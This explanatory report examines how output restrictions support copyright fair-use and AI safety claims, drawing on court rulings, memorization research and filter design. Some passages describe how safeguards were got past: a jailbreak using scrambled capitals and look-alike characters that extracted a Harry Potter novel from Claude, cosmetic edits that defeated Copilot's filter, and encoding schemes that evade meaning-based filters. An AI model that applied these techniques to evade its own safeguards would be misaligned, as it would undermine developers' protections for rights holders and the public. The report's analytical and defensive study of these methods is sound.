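# Output restrictions as the basis of legal and safety claims about AI systems

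## What does it mean for a claim to depend on an output restriction?

An output restriction is a measure that makes a computer system show its users less than it holds or could produce. Examples include a search engine that displays two lines of an article and a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. The leading US ruling on such a measure concerns Google Books. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the rights holders, and its search tool showed the public only short snippets of text. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this was fair use, the US copyright defence that allows some unlicensed copying, partly because a searcher could not gather enough snippets to replace a book.

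AI developers now make a similar argument. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copyrighted and some of it dangerous if misused. Developers can answer both concerns by saying that refusals and filters keep users from getting this material, whatever the model contains.

Written out, the argument has one form in law and in safety. A system holds material that must not reach the public. A restriction stands between the material and the user. Therefore the use is fair, or the system is safe to deploy. The conclusion is only as good as the restriction, because the material is still there. (A fair-use defence usually has other supports too, so a failed restriction may weaken it without sinking it.)

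A locked reference room has the same structure. Suppose a town library keeps two books in a room that readers may not enter. One is a novel still in copyright, and the other is a manual on making poisons. A clerk at a hatch looks things up for readers and will read out a sentence or two of the novel but nothing from the manual. The librarian can claim that the library does not give the novel away and that nobody learns to make poisons there. Both claims may well be true, but they depend on the lock and the clerk, and an inventory of the shelves would not support either.

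Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make a safety claim of this kind for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Their top-level claim is "Given safeguards, the AI assistant does not pose risk above a certain level". They assume that the same assistant without safeguards would meaningfully help users cause large-scale harm, so the claim depends on the safeguards.

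### What a language model holds

It is less obvious what it means for a model to "hold" a book than for a room to hold one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how language models work. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers run training text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. Most of a model's abilities come from a long first stage, pre-training, on internet-scale text. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make the model follow instructions and, among other things, decline certain requests. They then deploy it inside a larger system with an interface and, often, filters that check inputs and outputs.

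Nobody files the training text away in the weights, and much of what a model learns is general. But training can also leave particular passages there. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, set out definitions for a legal audience that separate what sits in the model from what comes out of it:

- Memorization: it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data.
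- Regurgitation: the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. A student who asks for help with an essay on a novel and gets back two pages of the novel has met it.
- Extraction: a user sets out to make the model generate the copy, and succeeds.

A model has memorized a novel if the novel's text is stored in the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs a chapter of it, whether or not the user wanted the chapter. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately writes a series of prompts that gets the model to output the chapter.

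Researchers mostly measure memorization through extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats a successful extraction as evidence that the text is inside the model, and calls this uncontroversial in machine learning. The match has to be long, because a shorter one may be a common phrase. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the field's minimum at 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 37 words. Even a long match proves nothing if the user typed the passage into the prompt and the model merely repeated it.

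Extracting a long passage from a model shows that the model memorized it, but a failed extraction does not show that the model memorized nothing, because, as Cooper notes, not all memorized text is extractable. If a chatbot never recites a novel, its model may not have memorized the novel, or an output restriction may have blocked the text so far.

### Claims that need no restriction

Users who see only an AI system's outputs cannot tell whether the model contains a poison manual that a filter withholds, or does not contain the manual at all. The claim that users cannot get the manual from the system depends on the output restriction only in the first case. If the model does not contain the manual, the claim remains true even when the filter fails or is removed.

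For text, the corresponding claim about a model is true almost by definition. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) states that a model cannot have memorized something it never saw during training, counting a near-duplicate as the thing itself. A developer who kept a novel and all near-copies of it out of the training data can therefore claim, without relying on an output filter, that the model has not memorized the novel. The developer may be mistaken because a copy slipped in, but someone can check the data for that, and whether the claim is true does not depend on what users try later.

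Know-how is harder to rule out than text. A model cannot have memorized a novel it never saw, but it might work out a procedure from related chemistry, so a developer has to test whether it can. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether developers can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pre-training data. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, withstood attempts to train the missing knowledge back in over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards that developers add after pre-training. The result matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. However, a filtered model could still use harmful knowledge that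 a user supplied in the prompt.

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe cannot make what they call an argument from inability, because its own tests have shown that the unrestricted model has the dangerous capability. It has to rely on an argument from safeguards instead.

### Against whom, with how much effort, for how long

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer has tried to block. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, needed one to extract the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model of 2025. The model declined when they gave it the book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. They then altered the instruction with scrambled capitals, shuffled words and look-alike characters. One of the first 258 versions worked, and they obtained 95.8 percent of the book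 almost verbatim by asking the model to go on.

Whether the restriction kept the book from users depends on which users are meant. It stopped anyone who asked once in plain English, but not someone with a script and some patience.

Security tests for doors and windows already tie their results to a specified kind of attack. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), the outcome of a break-in within a given time depends on the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. Testers simulate an attack by a spontaneous mob with readily available hand tools, and measure how long a crew needs to make an opening large enough for a test shape to pass through. The standard states that it cannot confirm "the absolute prevention of forced entries". Its results cover only the product as tested, and a manufacturer who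 changes the design must test again.

The claim that the reference room is secure becomes testable when it specifies what the room must withstand, for example that the door holds for fifteen minutes against four people with hammers and crowbars. Without those details, a defender of the claim can dismiss any successful burglar as unusually determined and treat any failed one as proof.

Clymer and colleagues specify the same details for their imaginary AI assistant. The user is a novice, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt at misuse means more than two weeks of trying. Hired testers attack the safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests they get through and in how many hours. The claim also requires that the developer can correct a growing risk within about a month, and that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is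 offered. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary placeholder, and a critic could reasonably object to the $30,000 as well. The claim doesn't cover a well-funded team with a trained chemist, but a critic can see that and ask who is dealing with such a team.

The time limit matters more for AI than for doors because once someone publishes a jailbreak, people who could never have devised it can copy it. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps testing after release and monitors social media and black markets for new jailbreaks.

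The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit limited its finding in much the same way. The finding covers a searcher who uses the snippet search, "even after long extended effort", and it covers the feature only "as presently structured". The judges had to consider hackers separately, using evidence about how Google guarded its servers, because a limit on search results doesn't stop someone from copying the files.

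Those who claim that a restriction fails should give the same details. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave commercial models further training and then prompted them for passages of copyrighted books. Cooper criticises the paper partly because it does not report what the experiments cost. Without that figure, a court cannot tell whether an ordinary reader would ever do this to avoid buying a book.

### Fair use, and the difference between copying and showing

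Cost matters to a court because of the way US law defines fair use. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, lists four factors, here in plain words:

1. What the copier uses the work for, including whether the use is commercial. Courts favour a "transformative" use, one that adds something new with a further purpose.
2. What kind of work it is, for instance fact or fiction. This rarely decides much.
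3. How much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was.
4. What the use does to the market for the work, or to its value.

Judges weigh the factors together, and the congressional report on the statute says that each case must be decided on its own facts. The party that relies on fair use bears the burden of proof, so a copier who cites an output restriction will probably have to show that it works.

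The Google Books court did not treat the copying of entire books as decisive against Google under the third factor, the amount used. Google's purpose required the whole text, because a search tool built on only half of each book could not reliably show whether a word appears in it. The court made the output restriction part of the legal test when it wrote that the amount copied matters less than "the amount and substantiality of what is thereby made accessible to a public" that might take it as a substitute for the original.

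The fourth factor, market harm, concerns whether people who might have bought the book would take the copy instead. The effect must be meaningful or significant, so some lost sales are tolerable. Here the court compared the price of a book with the labour of collecting scattered snippets, and found that the labour was far too great to be worthwhile. Market harm is a separate question from extraction, and Cooper warns against confusing the two. Outputting fifty tokens of a novel may prove that the model memorized them, but no one would decide against buying the novel because of it.

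Both factors rest on a distinction between copying a work and showing it. The copyright owner has separate exclusive rights to reproduce a work, distribute it and display it publicly, so a person can infringe by making a copy that nobody else ever sees. The HathiTrust Digital Library, a pool of scanned books from research libraries, is a nearly pure case of copying without showing. It stored complete copies, but according to the opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Week 9*, a set of course materials, a public search returned only the page numbers on which a word appeared and the number of times it appeared on each page. The appeals court found this to be fair use a year before it decided the case of Google, which also showed some text.

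A chatbot's function is to produce text, most of which, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, contains no protected expression from the training data. Where protected text can come out, the Office asks whether the developer has adopted adequate safeguards, as Google did. If the safeguards are effective, the amount copied may weigh less heavily against the developer. The Office notes that no available guardrail is infallible.

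Developers copy the training text before the chatbot has any users, and a filter they install later cannot undo that copying. The filter can help excuse the copying only if a court follows the Google Books judges and measures the amount used by how much of the text reaches the public.

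## Which limits did the Google Books ruling rest on?

How much of a book reached the public through Google Books depended on the rules that Google had built into snippet view. The authors who sued in 2005 objected to the scanning itself, but they also argued that the snippets gave readers a free substitute for their books. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit therefore described the rules in detail:

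- Google divided each page into eight horizontal strips, and each strip was one snippet. On a page of 24 lines, a snippet was three lines long.
- A search for a word or phrase showed at most three snippets from a book, and at most one from any page.
- The same search always returned the same three snippets, no matter how often someone ran it or from how many computers.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one complete page in every ten.
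- Google showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all that a reader wanted.
- From 2005, Google took any book out of snippet view if the rights holder asked it to through an online form.

Under these rules, a searcher who wanted more than three snippets could search for a different word. The trial judge, whose 2013 decision the appeals court upheld, noted that a series of slightly different searches would show one user many different snippets of Jim Bouton's *Ball Four*.

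The gap was hard to use because the strips were fixed. If the display centred on the search term, a reader whose snippet broke off mid-sentence could search for the last word she saw, get the next few lines, and repeat this down the page. With fixed strips, that search shows her nothing new from the page. To see the next strip, she has to guess a word that appears in it and nowhere higher on the page, and the page has to be one of the three that Google shows for that word. Even then, the next strip may be the blocked one.

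### How much a determined searcher could collect

Only the permanent blocking made any text completely unavailable. Blocking one page in ten removes 10 percent of a book, and blocking one snippet in eight on the remaining pages removes another 11.25 percent (0.9 ÷ 8), for a total of 21.25 percent. The court's figure was about 22 percent, perhaps because someone added 10 and 12.5 without allowing for the overlap. By either figure, more than three-quarters of the text remained available in principle.

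The trial judge considered how an "attacker" with a printed copy of the book might extract its text from Google Books. He would know exactly what to type and could search for words from each passage in turn. At best he would get a patchwork missing at least one snippet from every page and a tenth of the pages altogether. Someone who already has the book gains little from this, but the example shows the most text that any amount of searching could produce.

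For everyone else, the main obstacle was labour. To show that this obstacle was small, the plaintiffs' lawyers employed researchers who spent weeks running word searches on the plaintiffs' books. According to the full opinion, reprinted in the appendix to the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), a request that the Supreme Court take the case, the researchers found less than 16 percent of each book, usually in passages scattered through the text.

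These researchers worked for the side that wanted the restriction to fail, so their results are better evidence for Google than a test by its own staff would have been. The judges did not say how many people ran the searches or whether they used software, and a larger or automated effort might have retrieved more text. The court qualified its conclusion with the phrase "so far as the record demonstrates".

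The court then held that even 16 percent overstated what the searchers had gained. The judges wrote that if a search tool revealed every word of a book in alphabetical order, the result would have little value as a substitute for the book. Snippets were also fragmented, though less severely. Google divided pages by lines, so a snippet could begin and end in the middle of a sentence. Each search showed at most one snippet per page, so it was difficult and often impossible to follow an author's discussion of a topic from one snippet to the next.

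A coherent block of 16 percent, however, would raise "a very different question", which the court left open. In a 300-page book, that would be 48 consecutive pages. A searcher might gather as much text in scattered snippets, but a person could read the block continuously and might get a whole chapter of a story or the core of an argument. Lawsuits over chatbots that recite long passages now raise this open question.

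The court considered both the percentage of text shown and how much control the searcher had over which part she saw, because even a very short extract can be a good substitute if someone picks the right one. The plaintiffs had cited a case about telephone ringtones, which are also brief pieces of copyrighted works. The judges answered that a ringtone is the best-loved passage of a song, chosen by the seller for that reason, whereas a snippet is whatever lines surround the search term. In 1985 the Supreme Court had rejected a fair-use defence for copying only about 300 words, because they were "the heart of the book".

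### Why the court compared labour with the price of a book

Most people would rather pay $15 for a book than spend hours collecting scattered pieces of it through searches. Suppose the book has 300 pages, which contain 2,400 snippets. Sixteen percent of them is 384. If every search turned up three new snippets, collecting 384 would take 128 searches, or just over two hours at one search a minute. It would take longer in practice, because real searches would often repeat earlier snippets. The searcher would end up with 384 strips of text from all over the book.

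On this reasoning, the restriction could be breakable as long as the substitute took so much work to assemble, and was so poor, that few people would choose it over the original. But that choice could change with the price of the original or the work needed to assemble the substitute. The same rules would protect a $300 textbook less than a $15 novel, and software that easily collected and ordered the snippets would weaken them for every book.

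Some of the sales that authors lost to snippets did not count against Google. The judges gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin D. Roosevelt fell ill with polio. She searches for "Roosevelt polio", and a snippet from a biography gives her the year, 1921, so she has no reason to buy or borrow the book. But copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts, so Google could have told her the year in its own words. The court thought a snippet would rarely satisfy someone's interest in the writing itself.

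Four times in the opinion, the judges limited their conclusion to snippet view as it then stood. Google could change the feature whenever it liked, and the Authors Guild correctly complained that the court had relied on the text that Google "is currently choosing to display". The limits partly address this complaint, because Google could no longer rely on a finding about three-line snippets if it began to show whole chapters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

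### Hackers and the libraries' copies

The authors also argued that hackers might steal the complete scans from Google's servers and publish them. The judges rejected this claim, but wrote that a copier who unreasonably exposed a work to such a risk might well lose the fair-use defence, even if the copier had never intended the text to become public.

The court accepted Google's evidence that its scans were secure. Google kept them on computers walled off from the public internet and protected them in the same way as its own confidential information. The plaintiffs' own security expert had praised Google's systems, and the plaintiffs identified no thefts. They quoted a financial filing in which Google had warned investors that security breaches were possible, but the court thought this prudent warning fell far short of showing that Google's protections were weak. The court had already reached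 the same conclusion about HathiTrust, the research libraries' pool of scanned books, because nobody had rebutted its evidence of extensive security measures.

Google had also given complete digital copies to the libraries that lent it the books. By the time of the ruling, the libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million of these copies. The snippet rules did not apply to them. They were protected instead by each library's contract with Google, in which the library promised to obey copyright law and take precautions against the copies spreading to the public.

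The court found this sufficient. Each library received scans only of books it had supplied, and it could lawfully have made such scans on its own to run a search tool. On the evidence, the court considered the possibility that a library would misuse its scans "sheer speculation". If a library did misuse them, the authors could sue it, and they could also sue Google if Google had known of the misuse or encouraged it. The judges were thus willing to rely on a contract with a limited number of identifiable institutions that had their own legal duties. They did not have to consider whether similar promises from millions of anonymous searchers would have offered any protection.

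### Two services whose controls did not save them

Less than three years later, the same court reached the opposite result in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the transcripts searchable for business customers, who paid about $500 a month. A public relations firm could search for a client's product and get a list of clips that mentioned it. Each clip began 14 seconds before the search term and could run for up to ten minutes.

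TVEyes also limited clips to ten minutes and required clients to sign a contract agreeing to use them only for internal purposes. During the lawsuit, the company added a device that it said would stop clients from watching a whole programme as a series of consecutive clips. Fox disputed that the device worked, and the court decided the case without resolving that dispute.

The court did not need to settle that question, because a ten-minute clip can contain most news reports in full. A client who wanted to know what Fox had said about a product would get all of it from one clip, so stopping her from playing the next would protect none of the content she wanted. Google had dealt with the same problem by switching off snippets for dictionaries and cookbooks, since three lines are a tiny part of a dictionary but may be the whole entry someone is looking up. The judges called TVEyes "radically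 dissimilar" to Google Books and compared the size of the clip with what viewers wanted to see, a much stricter test than comparing it with a day's broadcasting.

The court also found that TVEyes was taking money that belonged to Fox. TVEyes's success showed that businesses would pay well for searchable clips, so Fox could have sold a licence for such a service or offered one itself. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. The law professor Goldman suggests in *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense* that this may be because the court had already ruled so strongly in favour of search in the HathiTrust and Google Books cases.

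In its 2018 TVEyes opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that Google prevented users from running repeated searches to assemble a coherent block of text. The judges in the 2015 Google Books case had found only that Google's rules made it hard for users to assemble anything useful, although they could run as many searches with different words as they liked. A lawyer who relies on the 2018 description may therefore overstate how strict the original restriction was.

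In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the controls governed who could read a book and for how long. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free. It lent one digital copy at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library kept out of circulation. Loans lasted up to 14 days, and the Archive said its software stopped borrowers from copying a downloaded book or opening it after the loan ended. The collection held 3.2 million copyrighted books, and users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

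The Archive suspended the one-to-one rule between March and June 2020, when the pandemic had closed libraries, and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Four publishers sued over 127 books. The suspension hurt the Archive's case, but the Archive would have lost even without it, because the court held that lending one digital copy for each printed one was not fair use either. The rule limited how many people could read a book at the same time, but every borrower still got the entire book, in order, for the same purpose as someone who had bought it.

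The judges cited a remark in the Google Books opinion that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had made its digitised books accessible to the public. The publishers were making that claim against the Archive. The Archive offered two expert reports that found no sign of lost sales, but they did not persuade the court, partly because one compared sales before and after June 2020 without allowing for other effects of the pandemic. The publishers had no sales analysis of their own and did not need one, because the Archive bore the burden of disproving market harm.

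### Restriction and purpose

The same appeals court decided all four cases about searching or lending copied material:

| Service | What a user could see | Court's view of the purpose | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust search (2014) | Page numbers and word counts | Strongly transformative | Yes |
| Google Books (2015) | Scattered three-line snippets | Highly transformative | Yes |
| TVEyes clips (2018) | Clips of up to ten minutes | Modestly transformative | No |
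| Internet Archive lending (2024) | Whole books | Not transformative | No |

The services that showed the least also had the most transformative purposes, so we cannot tell from the results alone whether the restriction or the purpose decided the cases. The judges' reasons are better evidence.

HathiTrust won without showing any text, and the court called a full-text searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use". Google's scanning and index would therefore probably have been fair use even if Google had never offered snippet view. The snippet rules mattered to the narrower question of whether Google could also show some of the text.

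For its snippets to be fair use, Google needed both a good purpose and an effective restriction. Snippets helped searchers decide whether a book was relevant. In the court's example, a book mentions "Einstein" 39 times, and the searcher can tell from a snippet whether the author is discussing Einstein's theories or has a cat of that name. This purpose favoured fair use only if the snippets did not add up to a competing substitute for the book. The judges said expressly that copying for a valuable and transformative purpose could still do too much harm if it revealed enough of the original. Google could therefore have lost its right to show snippets if the restriction had failed, however useful they were.

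The Authors Guild's petition challenging the ruling argued both that the court had let transformative purpose override the other statutory factors and that it had focused "almost entirely" on how little text Google displayed. The judges did rely on the transformative purpose and the limited display, but neither was their whole reasoning.

A service's purpose also affects how strict a restriction can be before the service becomes useless. A searcher who wants to know whether a book is relevant needs only a few lines, so Google could keep the snippets tiny and lose very little. TVEyes's clients wanted to watch the news item, so a limit short enough to protect Fox, say fifteen seconds, would have removed much of what they were paying for. Limiting the Internet Archive's readers to an eighth of a page would have defeated its purpose entirely, because it was lending whole books.

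None of these cases involved a service with strict output restrictions and little or no transformative purpose. Such a service might win if it clearly did no harm to sales, since the Google Books judges repeated the Supreme Court's statement that a transformative use is "not absolutely necessary" for fair use. But it would lack a strong claim to transformative purpose, the argument that mattered most for Google under the first factor.

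## How do restrictions on AI outputs work, and what can they not catch?

Google could enforce its snippet rules without analysing the books' content, because every snippet came from a numbered strip on a numbered page. A chatbot generates its answers a word at a time, so its developer needs other ways to keep protected or dangerous text from users.

George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and other authors sued OpenAI for training models on their books, and in September 2026 the company asked a federal court in New York to find fair use without a trial. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists four measures against regurgitation, which is when a model reproduces text from its training data. OpenAI removes duplicates from the training data, adjusts the training procedure, trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters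 the outputs. This is a litigant's account of its own safeguards and covers older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that news publishers with a parallel case were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

Only the refusals and the filter are output restrictions. Removing duplicates and adjusting the training reduce what the model memorizes, so the restrictions have less to catch.

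### Reducing what the model memorizes

A model tends to memorize a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data. This is desirable for an idiom such as "the grass is always greener", but not for a paragraph of a bestseller that hundreds of reviewers have quoted. OpenAI concedes that pre-training gives a model no way to distinguish the two, since both are sequences that recur.

OpenAI has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019, when it worked on GPT-2. For GPT-3, it began to remove near-duplicates too. Later it also looked for repeated phrases, because two otherwise different book reviews can quote the same paragraph.

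OpenAI also adjusts training for the same purpose. Training covers the whole data set before repeating any excerpt. OpenAI also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both make it harder for the model to fit the peculiarities of a single text.

None of this guarantees that a model won't memorize a particular passage. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that a model can memorize a passage that appears only once in its training data. Differentially private training provably limits how much any single example can influence the model. But it produced worse models, and in 2022 no leading large language model used it.

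### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers show the model requests it should decline, along with suitable refusals, and adjust its weights until it reliably refuses such requests. OpenAI writes that it was "enormously successful" at this by its own internal evaluations, though it gives no refusal rate in its description of the training. The company continued to improve the training through 2023 and 2024.

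When a model is trained to refuse, the network that memorized a passage also produces the refusal. No separate component checks the answer, and the passage remains in the network after training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cite two findings from 2024 on how little such training can change. In one, a common training method taught a model to avoid harmful material without removing it. In the other, safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response.

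A refusal also depends largely on the model treating the request as one it should decline. The student who wanted help with her essay and got two pages of a novel never asked for copyrighted text, so her question contained little to trigger a refusal. To catch that case, the developer has to check the answer itself.

### How a Bloom filter checks an answer

Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training text would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences belong to a set. The filter consists of a long row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. Each hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, and that number gives a position in the row.

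1. To index a sequence, the developer runs it through each hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1.
2. The developer repeats this for every sequence on the list. Some positions coincide, and those bits simply stay at 1.
3. When the model writes an answer, the software runs each sequence in it through the same hash functions and looks up the bits.
4. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the index. If all of them are 1, the software treats the sequence as a match.

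Suppose the row has 20 bits and there are three hash functions. Indexing the first line of a novel sets bits 3, 8 and 17 to 1. If the model later writes that line, the software finds three 1s and reports a match. It can never miss the line, because no step turns a 1 back into a 0. If the model changes one word, the new version might hash to positions 5, 8 and 12, and the software lets it through if any of those bits is 0.

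The filter can err in the other direction, since other sequences may happen to have set all the bits that a harmless one hashes to. If the row has m bits, the index holds n sequences and there are k hash functions, the developer has set a bit kn times. Any given bit escapes each of these with probability 1 − 1/m, so it is still 0 at the end with a probability of about e^(−kn/m). A false match needs k bits that are all 1, which happens with a probability of about

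(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. About half the bits are therefore 1, and the false positive rate is 0.503^7, or about 0.8 percent. An index of a billion sequences then fits into 1.25 gigabytes.

Each check has an error rate of 0.8 percent, and a 500-token answer requires 491 checks, one for each run of ten tokens, so about four would trigger false matches. A developer who wants to block whole answers needs a sparser index. With 20 bits per entry and 14 hash functions, the error rate falls to about one in 15,000, so roughly one 500-token answer in 30 contains a false match.

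OpenAI's filter checks answers against only a subset of the company's training text, an index of sequences that internal tests found its models were prone to regurgitate. The filter has a perfect record on indexed text, but it will not catch a passage that the tests missed. OpenAI also installed it after its models were in use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter was installed.

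### Why near copies pass

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested a filter of this kind by building it into the text generation of GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. Each time the model chose a token, the filter checked the ten-token sequence that the token would complete. If that sequence was in the index, the model had to use its next-best token instead.

The filter prevented almost all exact copying. The version with 6 billion weights reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and four with it. The researchers had indexed only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data, and these four were rarer than that.

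Many near copies still got through. The filter might make the model change one token in ten before it returned to the original text. The model would swap "and" for "&", misspell a word or move a comma, which a reader would hardly notice. In a separate count without the filter, including near copies as much as doubled the number of passages that Ippolito and colleagues classed as memorized. They warned that their threshold for a near copy was rough and could err either way.

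In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot already had an optional filter like this, which hid suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot declined to complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but it wrote the function out when researchers made cosmetic changes to the request. It also produced near copies, with small errors and changes in capitalisation, when nobody was trying to get round the filter.

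Stricter matching also produces unwanted matches. In one test, 89 percent of reference summaries of US congressional bills contained at least one match with the filter's index. Some matches occurred by chance, since the filter had a 1 percent error rate. Others came from phrases such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974", which anyone writing about the subject has to use.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes software that uses a Bloom filter to index every run of 25 characters in a collection of copyrighted text, then joins neighbouring matches. If 76 runs match, each starting one character after the last, the software reports one quotation of 100 characters. It also merges short quotations that overlap enough, which helps to reveal near copies made up of them. The method is certain to find every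 quotation of at least 25 characters (about five English words) from the indexed collection.

A thorough paraphrase may contain no run of words that matches the source, so a filter that looks for matching text can miss it. That is often tolerable for copyright, which doesn't protect facts, but it is a serious gap for dangerous knowledge, because instructions for making a poison work just as well when reworded.

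### Filters that judge meaning

To catch paraphrases, developers use a classifier, a second model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The classifier can examine the user's request, the model's answer or both, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Ball and colleagues mention Meta's Llama Guard and content filters from Microsoft and Nvidia.

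Unlike a Bloom filter, which never misses a sequence in its index, a classifier can miss any text, even one very similar to a text it learned from. Lowering its threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Suppose one request in 10,000 seeks dangerous help, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It will then raise about 50 false alarms for every dangerous request. Most of the users wrongly flagged will be students, nurses or novelists with a good reason to ask, so developers are under pressure to raise the threshold.

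Filters and refusals can also fail together. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish safeguards inside the model from those in the system around it. Despite these safeguards, they obtained near-verbatim book text from all four commercial systems they tested.

### Limits on length, rate and access

A length limit does not require any judgement about what a text means. OpenAI applies one when ChatGPT searches the web. In its companion filing against the news publishers, OpenAI (2026) explains that ChatGPT receives excerpts from several web pages, does not display them, and writes its own answer from the facts in them. The model limits how many words from any one source can appear. Since OpenAI attributes the limit to the model, it may be an instruction the model follows rather than a counter that cuts the text off. An instruction is weaker because a model can fail to follow it.

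Limits on the rate of requests work in a similar way. If a service limited answers to 100 words and each account to 50 answers a day, copying an 80,000-word novel would take one account at least 16 days. Few readers would choose that over buying the book. But a 100-word limit would also rule out much of what people want from a chatbot, and an answer that short might still give an expert the one dangerous fact they lack.

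Developers can also restrict who can use certain features. Some of OpenAI's model settings are available only through its interface for software developers, not in ChatGPT. Other restrictions are rules for users. In a January 2024 statement on journalism, OpenAI said that its terms of use forbid deliberately manipulating its models into regurgitating text. Unlike Google's contracts with the libraries, these terms apply to more than a billion people, and they don't by themselves prevent anyone from breaking them.

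### A known maximum

Google's limits applied to lookups in a fixed database. Of the 2,400 snippets in a 300-page book, only 1,890 could appear. Google could work this out before anyone ran a search, and no query could raise the number. An unexpected query returned one of the permitted snippets or nothing.

A chatbot has no such list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it could in principle write about 10^470 different 100-token answers. Nobody can mark the forbidden ones in advance, so the filter has to classify each answer as it appears. Any answer the filter doesn't flag reaches the user, whereas snippet view hid everything outside the permitted strips.

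This difference affects a comparison in OpenAI's filing against the publishers. The company notes that the publishers' experts extracted a smaller share of an article than the 16 percent of a book that searchers found in Google Books. Both numbers show how much a particular team found with the effort it made. But Google's rules also set a maximum of about 79 percent, regardless of effort. OpenAI can offer no equivalent maximum for the model as a whole, so a more skilful team might extract far more, up to whatever the model has memorized.

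A developer who indexes a fixed collection of books can promise, before release, that the system will not reproduce any passage from them over a certain length word for word. The developer cannot make a comparable promise about a filter that judges meaning.

### Proofs about what filters can guarantee

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that such filters cannot catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a rule that passes permitted texts and replaces all others with a harmless message such as a refusal. It distinguishes filters based on patterns in the text from filters based on its meaning, and most of its argument concerns the second kind.

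Glukhov and colleagues first consider programs, since language models also write code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can read any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to real ones. Glukhov and colleagues reply that malware detection has still proved very hard in practice.

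Their main result covers texts of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user describes.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can undo the disguise.
- The filter sees only the output and does not know which rule the user has in mind.

A wartime censor faced the same difficulty. If a letter said that Aunt Mary had recovered, the censor could not tell from the words whether the correspondents had agreed that this meant a ship had sailed.

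The proof generalises the example. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The permitted text might therefore be an encoding of the forbidden one, so the filter would have to block it. Since this applies to every permitted text, the filter must block everything or allow everything.

The strict result depends on demanding assumptions. Models in 2023 often made mistakes when applying complicated rules, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to help, and models have since become far more capable. An attacker also needs a rule that makes the answer look harmless, and must find it without already knowing the answer. The strict result does not apply to a filter that sees both the user's request and the output.

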